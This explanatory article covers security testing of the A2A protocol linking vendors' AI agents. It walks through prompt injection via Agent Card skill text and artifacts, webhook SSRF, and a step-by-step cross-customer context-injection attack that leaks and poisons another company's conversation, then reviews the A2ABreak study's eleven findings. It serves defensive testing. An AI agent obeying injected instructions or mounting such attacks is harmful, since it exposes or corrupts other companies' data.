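# Security testing of interfaces that connect AI agents built by different vendors

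## How do agents from different vendors connect?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching a database, calling a tool or handing work to another agent. Companies build their agents on different models and frameworks. Without a shared standard, engineers had to write integration code for each pair of agents that needed to work together, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Open protocols now replace much of that code. The main protocol for traffic between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets one agent discover another, delegate tasks to it and receive results. A2A often runs beside the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which lets an AI application use tools and data sources, some of which are themselves agents.

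Every such connection also gives attackers a way in. A company that accepts requests from outside agents lets strangers write text that its model will process, and a company that sends requests receives text generated by someone else's model. Security testers try to find out what harm can pass through these interfaces, in either direction, before an attacker does. Much of this work resembles testing any web service, because A2A runs over ordinary web connections. It differs in that a language model interprets free text at each end, and the tester normally has access to only one end.

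Suppose company A gives its staff a finance assistant, and an employee asks it how much debt the company's three largest suppliers carry. The assistant doesn't have this data, so it passes the question to a research agent run by vendor B. B's agent then requests the suppliers' accounts from a data agent at vendor C. An agent that sends a request is a client agent, and one that receives it is a remote agent. B's research agent is both, because it receives a request from A's assistant and sends one to C's data agent. The three agents form a delegation chain, a series of agents in which each passes work to the next. Each request along the chain has a principal, which is the person, organisation or program whose identity and permissions the request carries. When a request reaches C, its principal might be the employee, company A or vendor B, and whether C releases the accounts may depend on which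 one it is.

### A2A's history and use

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) announced on 23 June that it had set up a project to run it. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol merged into A2A in August 2025. The Agent Network Protocol, a separate open-source project, is designed to connect agents across the open internet. It gives them decentralised identifiers, which are not issued by a central registry.

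Version 1.0 of A2A, the first stable specification, came out in March 2026, according to the projects' own pages, including Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) and the Agentic AI Foundation's site. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), a developer guide on the foundation's site, gives the date as 12 March. Secondary pages give conflicting dates. On 17 August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also hosts MCP. Axios reported the move in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Version 1.0 was still current when the second part of Ghumare's guide appeared on 1 September.

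It is harder to establish how widely companies use A2A. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations and reported production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but named no deployments. The Agentic AI Foundation later named some. Huawei uses A2A between Celia, the assistant built into its operating system, and the agents inside phone apps. Tencent's WeChat is integrating with such assistants so that users can start messages and calls through them. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon's AWS let customers host A2A agents. All of this information comes from organisations that promote the protocol. The number of supporters also doesn't show how much they use it, and neither announcement gives the number of tasks that pass from one company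 to another. The phone deployments are closest to the case of A, B and C, because one vendor's assistant hands work to another vendor's software.

Before sending anything, a tester has to know that deployed interfaces use different versions of A2A. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced the move of its Agent Framework for .NET to version 1.0 in April, and Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents a version 1 service. Product documentation from Corti and Vectara, in both cases titled *A2A Protocol*, describes interfaces that still implement version 0.3. The two versions differ in field names, method names and the way a program recognises an object's type, so a parser written for one will misread the other. Libraries have also lagged behind the specification. According to Ghumare, the JavaScript development kit reached general availability for 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after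 the specification.

### One request, from A to B

Ghumare reduces A2A to four objects: the Agent Card, the message, the task and the artifact. The request from A to B passes through them in that order. The details below follow version 1.0 of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* as of mid-2026.

A's assistant first needs B's Agent Card, the JSON document in which a remote agent states its name, skills, address and authentication requirements. (JSON is a plain-text format for structured data.) B publishes the card at a fixed path on its domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A could also find it in a catalogue of agents, or A's engineers could have entered the address by hand. A short card for B might look like this:

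```json
{
  "name": "Supplier Research Agent",
  "description": "Compiles financial reports on companies.",
  "provider": {
    "organization": "Vendor B",
    "url": "https://vendor-b.example"
  },
  "version": "2.3.0",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    {
      "url": "https://agents.vendor-b.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0"
    }
  ],
  "capabilities": {
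    "streaming": true,
    "pushNotifications": true
  },
  "securitySchemes": {
    "token": { "httpAuthSecurityScheme": { "scheme": "Bearer" } }
  },
  "securityRequirements": [ { "token": [] } ],
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain", "application/json"],
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "debt-report",
      "name": "Debt report",
      "description": "Reports the debt of named companies.",
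      "tags": ["finance", "suppliers"],
      "examples": ["How much debt does this company carry?"]
    }
  ]
}
```

B describes itself in `name`, `description` and `provider`, while `version` is the version of the agent, not of A2A. `supportedInterfaces` lists the addresses where the agent accepts requests, each with its protocol version and its binding, which is the format used to send requests. B lists these entries in order of preference, and A's software uses the first one it can handle. If several agents or customers share an address, an entry may also include a `tenant` string, which the client must repeat in every request so that the server can route it.

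`capabilities` declares which optional features the agent supports. If a card does not declare support for push notifications, the server must return a specific error whenever a client tries to set them up. `securitySchemes` and `securityRequirements` tell the client how to authenticate. (The specification's table of fields uses the name `securityRequirements`, but its sample card uses `security`.) The input and output modes are the kinds of content that the agent accepts and returns. An optional `signatures` field, not shown above, can hold cryptographic signatures that let a client check that nobody has altered the card.

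The `skills` matter most to the model on A's side. Each skill consists of a name, a description, some tags and perhaps a few sample requests, and the protocol gives it no formal meaning. Ghumare points out that a model or a routing table that somebody maintains therefore still has to match tasks to agents. If A leaves the choice to its model, the text B wrote goes straight into that model's input. This creates a first opportunity for prompt injection, in which a model follows text as an instruction when it should have treated it as data.

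A must then authenticate itself to B. The card above specifies a bearer token, a secret string that gives access to whoever presents it. A card may instead specify an API key, OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. A obtains the token outside A2A, for example when the two companies sign their contract, and attaches it to every request. B must authenticate each request and then apply its own rules to decide what the caller may do. A should also check B's TLS certificate, which ties the encrypted connection to B's domain.

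A2A leaves identity to this layer of tokens and certificates. A message has fields for its sender's role, its content and its place in a conversation, but no dedicated field for the person on whose behalf it was sent. A can put the employee's name in the free-form `metadata`, or the two companies can agree on an extension or a token that identifies the employee. Otherwise, B can identify only company A as the source of the request.

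A's assistant now sends its message:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-001",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      { "text": "How much debt do these three suppliers carry?" },
      { "data": { "suppliers": ["S-104", "S-221", "S-305"] } }
    ]
  },
  "configuration": { "returnImmediately": true }
}
```

The sender creates the `messageId`, which B may use to recognise duplicates. `role` has only two meaningful values, `ROLE_USER` for messages from the client and `ROLE_AGENT` for messages from the server. The label "user" can mislead because a program wrote the message and no human may have seen it. `parts` holds the content. Each part contains exactly one of the following: text, structured data, the raw bytes of a file, or the address of a file, which the receiver must fetch.

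*Life of a Task*, a page of the project's documentation, describes two ways B can answer. For a quick question, B may return a plain message and keep no record of the exchange. For longer work, it creates a task, A2A's unit of delegated work, which has a defined series of states and an identifier. B's server generates the identifier, and A cannot choose it. The task usually has a `contextId` too, which identifies its context, the conversation that related messages and tasks belong to.

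The specification contradicts itself again on when B must reply. Its description of the send operation requires an immediate return, but its configuration section makes the call wait by default until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare treats waiting as the default and says it causes many timeouts. A can avoid this ambiguity by setting `returnImmediately`.

A task then moves through the states below. In transmitted messages, each name has the prefix `TASK_STATE_`. A ninth value, `UNSPECIFIED`, stands for an unknown state.

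| State | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | active | the remote agent has acknowledged the task |
| `WORKING` | active | work is in progress |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | interrupted | the remote agent needs more information |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | interrupted | the work needs a credential or an approval |
| `COMPLETED` | terminal | the task finished successfully |
| `FAILED` | terminal | the task ended in an error |
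| `CANCELED` | terminal | the task stopped before completion, on request |
| `REJECTED` | terminal | the remote agent declined the work |

The remote agent reports all of these itself. `COMPLETED` means only that B says it has finished, and A's only other evidence is what B delivers.

Suppose B's agent cannot tell whether the employee wants figures for the last financial year or the last quarter. It moves the task to `INPUT_REQUIRED` and attaches a message with the question. A's assistant replies with a new message that carries the same `taskId`, and the task continues. If A also includes a `contextId` from a different conversation, B must reject the message.

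The pause for authorisation needs more care because it can pass from one agent to another. Suppose C releases supplier accounts only after someone at company A accepts its licence terms. C's agent moves its task with B to `AUTH_REQUIRED`. B cannot accept the terms for A, so it moves its own task with A to the same state and passes the request on, and A's assistant shows it to the employee. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* permits such chains. It recommends sending the resulting credential directly to the agent that asked for it, over a separate secure channel, because every agent in the chain could read a credential sent back inside the messages. Ghumare cautions that the pause does not itself authorise anything, and that an agent should not assume a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task.

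When B's agent has its answer, it attaches an artifact to the task. An artifact is a remote agent's output, such as a report or a data file, and has the same kinds of parts as a message. Here it might hold a short written comparison and a table of figures as structured data. Under the specification, agents should return results as artifacts, and clients must not rely on messages for anything critical, because the server decides which messages it stores and a client that loses its connection may miss some. A tester who later reviews the agents' exchange may therefore find messages missing from B's history of the task.

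Once B sets the task to `COMPLETED`, any further message to it produces an error. If the employee has a follow-up question, A's assistant opens a new task under the same `contextId` and can list the old task in a field for references. B may keep conversation history and model input under that `contextId` across tasks, so A does not have to resend earlier information, but text from an earlier task can also influence a later one.

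### Bindings and updates

The message above would travel over one of three standard bindings. HTTP+JSON uses ordinary web requests to addresses such as `/message:send` and `/tasks/{id}`. JSON-RPC also runs over HTTP but sends every request to a single address and names the operation, such as `SendMessage`, in the body. gRPC runs over HTTP/2 and encodes the same objects in Protocol Buffers, a compact binary format. A Protocol Buffers file is also the authoritative definition of A2A's data objects, whichever binding an agent uses. Vendors may add their own bindings.

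An agent that offers several bindings must provide the same operations through each, return equivalent results and support the same authentication schemes. This helps testers, because the same request sent through two bindings should meet the same permission check. Error codes differ in form. A request for a task that does not exist returns -32001 in JSON-RPC, `NOT_FOUND` in gRPC and 404 over HTTP+JSON. In every binding, the client must state its protocol version with each request, in a header or its equivalent. A server treats a missing version as 0.3, so a client that omits it may use an older protocol than its developers intended.

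Supplier research may take B's agent twenty minutes, so A needs a way to follow its progress. A can poll, asking for the task's current state every so often. Polling requires extra requests and A learns of changes late, but it works even if A's firewall blocks all incoming traffic. With streaming, A holds a connection open and B sends each change of state and each piece of an artifact as it occurs. B must send the same events, in order, to every client watching the task. If the connection breaks, A can subscribe again and first receives the task's current state, though it may have missed messages in between.

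In the remaining method, push notification, A registers a webhook, a web address where its server listens, and B sends an HTTP request to that address whenever the task changes. A doesn't need to keep a connection open, so this method suits work that lasts for hours. B must try to deliver each notification at least once and may deliver it twice, so A's server has to tolerate duplicates. The server also has to check that A created the task and that the notification really comes from B. A provides a credential for the second check when it registers the webhook.

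Push notifications reverse the usual direction of traffic, because the client provides an address and the server sends requests to it. A malicious client could provide an address inside B's private network, which B's server can reach but outsiders cannot. Making a server send requests to an address the attacker chose is called server-side request forgery (SSRF). The specification recommends that agents refuse private and local addresses. A message part that contains a file's address raises the same problem, because the receiver fetches the file from an address the sender chose.

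### What A cannot see

During this exchange, A's assistant has received a card, a task identifier, a sequence of states, some messages and an artifact. It has not learned which model B uses, what instructions B gave that model, what B's agent remembers from other customers or which tools it called. This design principle is called opaque execution in A2A, and it means that agents cooperate without revealing their reasoning, memory or tools. It suits vendors because B can sell research without revealing its methods, and can replace its model without asking A.

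The drawback is that A has no record of where its question went. The protocol does not require B to disclose that it consulted C, and the employee would never have heard of C if C had not asked for approval. The identifier of A's task does not help to find C's part of the work, because C's server generated its own identifier for its task with B. Reconstructing the whole path requires a trace, a set of linked records that follow one request through several systems. To produce one, the companies have to pass on a common identifier and keep compatible logs. Ghumare reports that builders complain about the lack of such traces, because each layer has its own instrumentation.

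### Where MCP comes in

MCP, which its maintainers revised in July 2026, standardises how an application or agent uses tools, data and services. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, MCP connects an agent to these capabilities, while A2A connects it to other agents. The same request can need both protocols. B's research agent receives the task over A2A, reads a market database and runs a spreadsheet tool over MCP, then returns the artifact over A2A.

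The division is less tidy in practice because a tool can contain a language model. Vendor C could offer its data agent through A2A, with a card and tasks, or wrap the same agent as an MCP tool called, say, "get company accounts". In the second case, B's agent sees a tool with a description, inputs and an output, and may not be able to tell that another agent, with its own instructions and weaknesses, produces the answer. Traffic between agents then flows over MCP, which most people associate with databases and calculators. A tester who looks only at A2A endpoints would miss this traffic and anything that C's agent calls in turn.

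### What a tester can examine, and where an attacker can stand

A tester can begin by reading the specification, before running any software. Its rules are normative requirements, graded MUST for an obligation, SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer may set aside with good reason, and MAY for an option. These grades determine how much protection another company can count on. For example, B MUST authenticate every request but only SHOULD refuse private webhook addresses, so it could meet every MUST and still let a client make B's server send requests into B's own network. The tester can also find contradictions at this stage, such as the one about when a send request returns.

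A conformance test checks whether the software does what the specification requires. Every test needs a test oracle, the rule that decides whether the test passed or failed. For software, the oracle can be short. For example, when a test sends a message to a completed task, the server passes if it returns the prescribed error.

The agents' behaviour also needs testing. B's server may handle every request correctly and still return an artifact containing an instruction for A's model to send the supplier list elsewhere. Whether A's assistant obeys depends on the model, its instructions, the tools it can reach and partly on chance, since the same input can produce different actions on different runs. A single trial is therefore weak evidence. The oracle, the rule for judging whether a test passed, also takes more thought, because testers must decide in advance whether an assistant that mentions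 the instruction, or starts to follow it and stops, has failed.

An attacker can act as the client, the remote agent or an intermediary. As the client, it can send B any messages, files and webhook addresses that B's server accepts, and try to reach data or tools that belong to B or its other customers. As the remote agent, it writes the card that A reads before making contact, and the questions, status messages and artifacts that A receives afterwards. An intermediary, such as a gateway that routes requests or an agent in the middle of a chain, can read, alter or withhold what passes between two parties. The vendor need not be dishonest in any of these cases, because an attacker can break into an honest vendor's agent or steer it with a poisoned document. An attacker who controls B's research agent holds all three positions, because that agent is the remote agent to A, the client to C, and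 the only link between them.

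## What attacks remain when every agent follows the specification?

A tester can look for flaws in A2A before running any agent by working out what its rules allow. If vendor B's software obeys every rule but a hostile customer can still use it to read company A's data, the flaw is in the rules, and every other vendor that implements them correctly has it too. Conformance tests cannot find such a flaw because the software does what the specification requires.

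Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas built a tool, A2ABreak, to search version 1.0 of A2A for flaws of this kind (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026, *A2ABREAK*). The tool uses language models to turn the specification's prose into a map of the protocol, then looks for attack paths on that map. They report eleven vulnerabilities, though some depend on how one reads the specification.

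### From prose to attack paths

The tool first breaks the specification into single statements. One pass collects definitions, such as the states a task can be in, the fields an object must have and the state changes that a table or diagram implies. Another pass collects only the sentences that contain a requirement keyword such as MUST, SHOULD or MAY. The tool merges the two lists, removes duplicates and checks each statement against the original text to catch any rule the model added. This produced 929 statements.

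Only 283 of them describe a state or a change of state. The tool uses these to build a finite-state machine, which consists of states (the conditions an exchange can be in) and transitions between them. Each transition has an event that triggers it and may have a condition that must hold first. For example, an agent must reject a message whose `contextId` doesn't match its `taskId`. This rule becomes a transition to an error, triggered by the message's arrival on condition that the two identifiers don't match.

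A2ABreak builds a separate state machine for each of six stages: discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination. It then joins them and merges duplicates, reducing the number of transitions from 245 to 76. The finished machine has 37 states, many more than a task has, because it also covers steps such as fetching an Agent Card. People check the output between the main steps.

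A language model then searches the machine for patterns that often accompany security flaws, such as a sensitive step that requires no permission, a missing check between one stage and the next, or a state that an attacker can reach without the steps that should come before it. Lotfi and colleagues define a vulnerability as a triple (π, ρ, φ), where π is a path through the machine, ρ is a security goal that the path violates, and φ is the missing mechanism that would have prevented the violation. The specification itself must state the goal, and no rule of any grade may block the path.

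The tool therefore tries to refute each candidate. It rebuilds the path from existing states and transitions, then walks through it with every party following the rules. It also searches the whole specification for a rule that forbids the path or a section that contains the supposedly missing mechanism. Three authors reviewed the surviving candidates by hand, spending about 15 minutes or less on each.

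### What full compliance means

Lotfi and colleagues call a party fully compliant if it satisfies every MUST and SHOULD and switches on every optional safeguard, such as signed Agent Cards. This is much stricter than what A2A requires. The attacker is fully compliant too. It holds valid credentials and sends only messages that the protocol allows.

Which findings count depends on the assumption that every agent follows the specification. If B's server sent requests to a private webhook address, for example, A2A's maintainers could fairly reply that B had ignored their advice. They couldn't give that reply if an attack worked even though everyone had taken all the advice, and only a change to the specification could then protect every user.

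The analysis excludes programming errors, badly configured encryption and attackers who intercept network traffic. Real vendors also skip recommendations, so a deployed A2A agent may have many weaknesses beyond the eleven.

### The eleven findings

| Stage | Finding | The gap | At risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unattested skill claims | Nobody verifies the skills that an agent advertises | Confidentiality, integrity |
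| Discovery | Signing-key trust gap | The rules don't settle which keys a client should trust for a card's signature | Confidentiality |
| Initiation | Cross-client context injection | No explicit rule gives a context an owner | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Task execution | Leak after revocation | An open stream can outlast the permission to read it | Confidentiality |
| Task execution | Artifact chunk integrity | Pieces of an artifact carry no number or checksum | Integrity |
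| Task execution | Concurrent access | A task can change between a check and the action that relies on it | Integrity, confidentiality |
| Task execution | Unverified webhook address | A client need not prove that it controls the address | Availability, confidentiality |
| Interruption | Authorisation scope amplification | An approval can end up covering more than the user intended | Confidentiality, integrity |
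| Interruption | Multi-hop identity loss | The original principal's identity does not travel down the chain | Confidentiality |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents can wait for one another indefinitely | Availability |
| Interruption | No timeout | A paused task can wait indefinitely | Availability |

Lotfi and colleagues work through an attack each for skill claims, context injection and identity loss. For the other eight findings, they list the type of threat and the relevant sections of the specification, so readers have to work out from those sections how each attack would work.

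Of the eleven findings, four are in interruption, the smallest stage by every measure, and none are in authentication. The researchers take the number of transitions per statement as a sign of where attacks are likely to concentrate, and authentication has three times as many as discovery.

### One customer inside another's conversation

Suppose company A's assistant has been consulting company B's research agent for a week under a single `contextId`, X. An employee has asked about the debts of three suppliers and mentioned that A plans to replace one of them. B's agent keeps this history under X. Company D, another customer of B, has its own account and a valid token, and has somehow learned X.

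D sends an ordinary message that asks for a summary of the conversation so far. The message includes X but no `taskId`, which the specification permits as a way to start a new task within an existing conversation. B's server handles it as follows:

1. It authenticates D's token, which is valid.
2. It checks that the `contextId` and the `taskId` match. D supplied no `taskId`, so there is nothing to compare.
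3. It creates a new task in context X. The task belongs to D, so D may read the result.

The server never compares D with the customer who started X. B's agent then gives its model the history stored under X, because the specification recommends using a shared context to make answers relevant. The model answers D from that history, so D learns which suppliers A is investigating and which one A plans to drop.

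B would have refused a direct request for A's tasks. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires a server to verify that the caller may see a task before returning it, and to leave other customers' tasks out of any list. D passes these checks because it reads only its own task, but the model wrote the answer in that task after reading A's conversation.

The attack also works in the other direction, and D can repeat it as often as it likes. D's message stays in the history, so D could use it to claim falsely that a supplier has restated its accounts. When A next asks about that supplier, B's agent may rely on that claim. A would see a completed task from its usual vendor, with no error to suggest interference.

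As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server tie each `contextId` to the authenticated client that created it. If a message came from anyone other than that client or a participant it had authorised, the server would have to return an authorisation error without touching the stored conversation.

If all of A's employees share one company token, the server would treat them as a single owner and still could not keep one employee out of another's conversation. The error could also reveal to D that X exists. A2A lets an agent accept identifiers that clients make up, and a server that does so would accept an unknown identifier but refuse X. A server can avoid this by storing each conversation under both the caller's identity and the `contextId`. If D then sent X, it would open a new, empty conversation.

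At least one vendor does something similar. Documentation from MuleSoft, an integration-software company, describes a broker that stores conversational memory under the user identity established at login. If the broker has no such identity, the memory feature stays off.

### How would an attacker learn the identifier?

The attack assumes that D knows X, but Lotfi and colleagues do not explain how D would find out. D could not realistically guess X if B uses random UUIDs, a common type of identifier with about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, but the specification gives UUIDs only as an example. An agent that accepts identifiers from clients might receive one built from a customer's name or an invoice number, which an outsider could guess.

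An attacker is more likely to get a `contextId` from a leak than by guessing it. In the HTTP+JSON binding, a client that lists the tasks in one conversation puts the `contextId` in the URL, which servers and proxies commonly log. Every status update sent to a webhook also contains it. Ghumare advises developers to label their monitoring records with the `contextId`, which helps trace faults but shows the identifier to everyone who can read those records. An agent in a delegation chain might also reuse the identifier when it contacts the next agent.

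This matters mainly because the specification doesn't call for software to treat the `contextId` as a secret, like a password. Ghumare warns that possession of a task's identifier should not by itself grant access to the task, and the same reasoning applies to contexts. A tester who controls two accounts with B can check for this flaw without first working out how X leaked. The tester starts a conversation with one account, plants a harmless made-up fact in it, and then uses the other account to ask for that fact with the same `contextId`. If B's agent repeats the fact, the server does not separate the two customers.

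### A missing rule, or a choice left to implementers?

Section 13.1 of the specification requires an authorisation check on every request, and it applies its limits to operations that access or list "tasks and other resources". AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a guide from an open-source project on agent infrastructure, also describes the checks as covering every operation. Lotfi and colleagues say the mandatory checks cover only operations on tasks, which is narrower than the text.

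A conversation could well count as one of those other resources. If so, B would violate a MUST requirement by answering D from A's history. Context injection would then not meet the researchers' own definition, which excludes any path that an existing rule blocks. They discarded four other candidates for that reason.

However, the specification never states that a context is a resource, and it leaves each vendor to define who may access what. B's developers could confirm that D may send messages and create tasks, and honestly believe they had complied. The rule is therefore better described as ambiguous than as missing. The proposed sentence on ownership would still be worth adding because it would remove the ambiguity.

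When the specification vaguely leaves a matter to implementers, the researchers do not treat it as deliberately excluded, so the gap can count as a vulnerability. One could object that web standards often leave sessions to the application, and that developers routinely tie a session to its user. A2A may also need some freedom here, since colleagues sometimes share a conversation on purpose. But this objection carries less weight between companies than within one, because one company cannot see how another stores its conversations. Without an explicit requirement, it has to ask the other company or run the test itself.

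The remaining gaps differ in who can close them. B can tie conversations to callers today, without any change to A's software or to A2A. One careful vendor can also close, or at least narrow, most of the gaps during task execution. Identity loss along a chain is harder to fix because every agent would have to pass on and check the same information, which requires a common standard.

Development kits are still adding security features that vendors need. *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026), an announcement from the Java application server project WildFly, describes per-user task authorisation as the main new feature of version 1.1.0 of the Java kit. It was published in June, three months after A2A 1.0.

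### Gaps while a task is running

A server must authenticate every incoming request, but a stream is one request that can stay open for hours. Suppose an employee of A opens a stream on a long research task and A withdraws her access ten minutes later. B would refuse any new request from her, but it may never recheck her permission for the open stream, so the remaining updates and artifacts could keep arriving. The specification recommends that agents support credential revocation but doesn't cover streams that are already open, and it requires the server to send each event to every active stream. Webhooks may have the same weakness, because a registration must last until the task ends or somebody deletes it. A tester can check for this by opening a stream, revoking the token and watching whether events still arrive.

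B may send a large artifact in pieces. Each piece has a flag indicating whether A should append it to what it already has, and another marking the last piece, but there is no sequence number, total length or checksum. This works on an unbroken stream, where B must send events in order. With webhooks, however, B may deliver a notification twice. A cannot distinguish a repeated piece from a new one with the same content, so a row of supplier debts might appear twice in the table. An intermediary could also drop a piece from the middle, leaving A with a shorter table that looked complete. If B signed a checksum of the whole artifact, A could detect both faults, though a dishonest B could still send false figures.

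The concurrency finding concerns a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which something changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. Suppose two employees of A can both send messages to the same task. One reads that B's agent is requesting approval to buy reports on three suppliers, and approves. Meanwhile the other adds ten suppliers to the task. If B processes the addition before the approval, the approval may cover thirteen reports. A2A's tasks have no version number, and a client cannot ask the server to accept a message only if the task is unchanged. The specification recommends the ETag header, the web's standard way to set such conditions, for Agent Cards but not for tasks.

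The researchers assume full compliance, so the server already refuses to send webhooks to private and local addresses, which prevents the plain form of SSRF. A client can still register a public address that belongs to someone else. B's server would then send that stranger a request for every change in the task, and an attacker who opened thousands of tasks could make B a source of unwanted traffic. If a client enters a wrong address by mistake, A's data could go to whoever runs it. The specification does not require B to send a test message and wait for the address's owner to confirm, but it does recommend lists of permitted addresses "where appropriate". A server that accepted only addresses agreed in the contract would stop this attack, so the finding seems to conflict with the claim that all eleven survive every optional safeguard.

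A tester should also test two gaps in the advice on private addresses. The numeric ranges it lists are all for IPv4, the older form of internet address. It also doesn't state whether the server should repeat the check before each delivery, although a domain name can point to a public address at registration and a private one later. The specification only recommends checks on webhook addresses, but its registration form for A2A's media type makes checks on file addresses mandatory.

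No rule limits how long a task may wait in `INPUT_REQUIRED`. A hostile client could open many vague tasks that make B ask for clarification, then never reply, leaving B to store the history and files for all of them. The specification recommends limiting the number of requests, which would slow the attack but not clear tasks that are already stuck. A malicious remote agent could also keep A's assistant waiting with endless requests for approval. Either side can protect itself by setting its own deadline, after which A can try to cancel the task or B can mark it as failed.

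The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is also inconsistent about what happens to a stream when a task pauses for authorisation. One section recommends keeping the stream open while the agent waits for a credential, but the description of streaming over HTTP+JSON specifies that the stream closes at any pause. A client that expects one behaviour and encounters the other may not notice when work resumes.

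### Checking the scores

Over five runs, A2ABreak proposed 17 different candidate attacks. Its automatic checks correctly rejected one and accepted the other 16. Three of the authors reviewed those 16, confirmed 11, found one duplicate, and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. Excluding the duplicate, 11 of 15 were real, a precision of 73.3%. Human review was needed to catch four of the five invalid candidates.

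Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds. It equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of true findings, FP the false ones and FN the real flaws that the method missed. With 11 true and 4 false findings, the score comes to 84.6% only if FN is zero:

2 × 11 / (2 × 11 + 4 + 0) = 22 / 26 = 84.6%

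The score therefore implies a recall of 100%. But nobody knows how many flaws A2A has, and the authors reviewed only what the tool had proposed, so a real flaw could count as missed only if the tool had proposed it and then wrongly rejected it. If an independent team found five more flaws, recall would fall to 69% and F1 to 71%. The F1 score is therefore not evidence that the search was thorough, though the precision figure is useful to testers because it shows that about one accepted candidate in four was wrong.

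The tool could miss some attacks. The researchers also ran it on 14 older protocols whose state machines experts had checked by hand. It recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, even after a language model had matched transitions that had different names. It would not find an attack that depends on a missing transition. It also produced 804 transitions in total, partly because it records more detail than the reference machines do. State machines also leave out the meaning of text, and none of the eleven findings concerns prompt injection, although a fully compliant agent can put hostile instructions in its Agent Card.

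For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, the model that A2ABreak uses for its harder steps, only the specification and asked it to propose attacks. In two runs it proposed nine, and A2ABreak's checks rejected all of them, mostly because existing rules forbade them. This supports using a state machine, though A2ABreak had five runs and the model had only two.

Lotfi and colleagues also wrote small formal models of context injection, identity loss and skill claims in Alloy and TLA+, two languages whose tools search automatically for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated rule. Each model included A2A's existing protections, but the tools still found an attack, which disappeared once the researchers added their proposed fix. This confirms that the attacks follow from the rules as the researchers understood them. It cannot settle whether section 13.1 already covers contexts, because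 the researchers built their own reading of that section into the model. They report no attack on running software and list that as future work.

The tool's main attraction may be its low cost. A complete run costs about $41 in model fees, whereas an earlier project on mobile-phone protocols needed roughly 2,800 hours of expert annotation. The maintainers could afford to repeat the analysis whenever the specification changes, as long as somebody checks the results by hand.

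### How earlier threat models compare

Most earlier studies of A2A's security used threat modelling, in which analysts list a system's parts, consider who might attack each one and rank the dangers. In a 2025 study, for example, Habler and colleagues applied a framework called MAESTRO to A2A, concentrating on Agent Card management, task integrity and authentication. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* explains that MAESTRO divides an AI system into seven layers, from the underlying model upwards, and places A2A in the agent framework layer. Habler and colleagues' approach covers a whole deployment, including parts that A2ABreak ignores, but doesn't check whether a particular sequence of messages satisfies every rule.

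*Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) proposes seven changes to protect sensitive data such as payment details, using a holiday booking as its example. The changes include short-lived tokens, narrower permissions, explicit consent and a way to send data directly to the party that needs it. Several would reduce the damage from a stolen credential, but none would stop D from entering A's conversation, because D uses its own valid token.

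*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol and Agora, a protocol through which agents negotiate their own message formats. Drawing on published work, it identifies twelve risks and rates the likelihood and impact of each while a system is being created, operated and updated. These ratings can help a company decide where to look first, but they rest on judgement. The study's one experiment measured how often an MCP client runs a tool from the wrong provider, and did not involve A2A.

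Lotfi and colleagues describe their A2ABreak paper as the first systematic security analysis of A2A, but they do not cite *A2ASecBench* (2026), for which Li, Chu and colleagues make a similar claim. *A2ASecBench* presents a set of security tests, including six concrete attacks, and sorts the risks into supply-chain manipulation and weaknesses in the protocol's logic. Lotfi and colleagues have a better case for the narrower claim that nobody had previously modelled A2A as a state machine to find vulnerabilities, although *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) had appeared in June.

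### Changes since the disclosure

Lotfi and colleagues consider context injection and identity loss the most severe findings, and they reported both to A2A's maintainers with the proposed fixes. The project's Technical Steering Committee replied, and the researchers say work on the specification is continuing.

The specification seems to have changed over the summer, though perhaps not in response to the researchers. Ghumare's caution that a credential obtained during one pause may not cover later messages is based on the specification as of 17 August. In June, the section on authorisation within tasks contained no such rule. If the maintainers added it, they have narrowed the gap that the researchers call authorisation scope amplification. There is no similar sign of a change for contexts. On 25 August, AGNTCY still described the `contextId` as an optional label that groups related work,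 and did not mention an owner.

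## How can a tester check whether software follows the specification?

Vendor B's software may break A2A's rules even where the rules are clear. In a conformance test, the tester picks one rule, sends a request that the rule covers, and checks whether the response matches what the rule predicts. The tester needs only an account with B and a copy of the specification, not B's source code.

To test the rule that an agent must reject a message whose `contextId` doesn't match its `taskId`, the tester opens two tasks in separate conversations. Both tasks stay active, because a server would refuse a message to a finished task anyway. The tester then sends a message with the first task's `taskId` and the second conversation's `contextId`. The server passes if it returns an error and the first task carries on as before. An error alone isn't enough, since the server might have given the text to its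 model before noticing the mismatch. The tester also sends the same message with the right `contextId`, which should succeed. Without this control, a server that rejected every message would pass.

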